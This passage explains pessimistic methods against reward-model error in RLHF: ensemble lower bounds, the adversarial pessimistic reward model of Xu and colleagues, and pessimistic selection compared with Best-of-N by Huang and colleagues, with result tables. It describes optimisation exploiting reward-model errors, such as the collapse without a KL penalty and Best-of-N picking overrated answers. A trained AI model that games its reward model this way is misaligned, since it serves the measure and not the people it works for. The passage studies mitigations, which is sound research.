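Suppose eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0. The average is 0.8. The formula gives 0.70 when β is 1 and 0.16 when β is 0.1. The bell-curve version gives 0.71 and −0.09 for the same values of β, and −0.09 is lower than any model's score.

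Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking an ensemble's lowest score can do worse than taking its average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. Better uncertainty estimates might help, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing ones perform inconsistently across datasets and measures.

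Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use an adversary instead of an ensemble. The adversary searches for a reward model that still fits the human comparisons but gives the smallest possible advantage to the answers that model itself would select. They tested the method with a billion-parameter language model that summarized online posts, and another language model judged how often its summaries beat human-written ones.

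| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented a collapse when there was no KL penalty, the usual safeguard, but lowered the win rate by about four points when the penalty was included, probably because the combination was too cautious. The best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above the best without it, so on this measure pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger on a second task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the best alternative scored 95.0%.

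### Choosing among many answers

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, generate N answers and return the one with the highest reward. This method, Best-of-N, applies the ordinary courier rule with thousands of answers in place of the couriers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that its regret can grow like √N · ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. Generating more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding one that the reward model badly overrates.

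Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method chooses each answer with probability proportional to max(0, score − λ), where a setting β determines the cut-off λ. Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With β at 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4, and the method picks the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. With β at 0.1, it always picks the first, as Best-of-N does. They prove that, for the right β, the regret is within a constant factor of the best possible and stays within this bound however many more answers are generated.

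They tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, using up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each cell gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's answers without selection, first for the pessimistic method and then for Best-of-N.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
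| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all. With LLAMA-RM, pessimism did not improve results on any task. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about four to six points on MMLU and MATH.

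The comparison also favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each test but kept N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, Best-of-N improved accuracy at first and reduced it only as N grew, so a smaller N would have avoided much of the loss. The pessimistic method may also need many answers to work well. Xu and colleagues got a low win rate with 64 answers, but left the method out of their comparison because they thought testing it with so few probably underestimated its performance.
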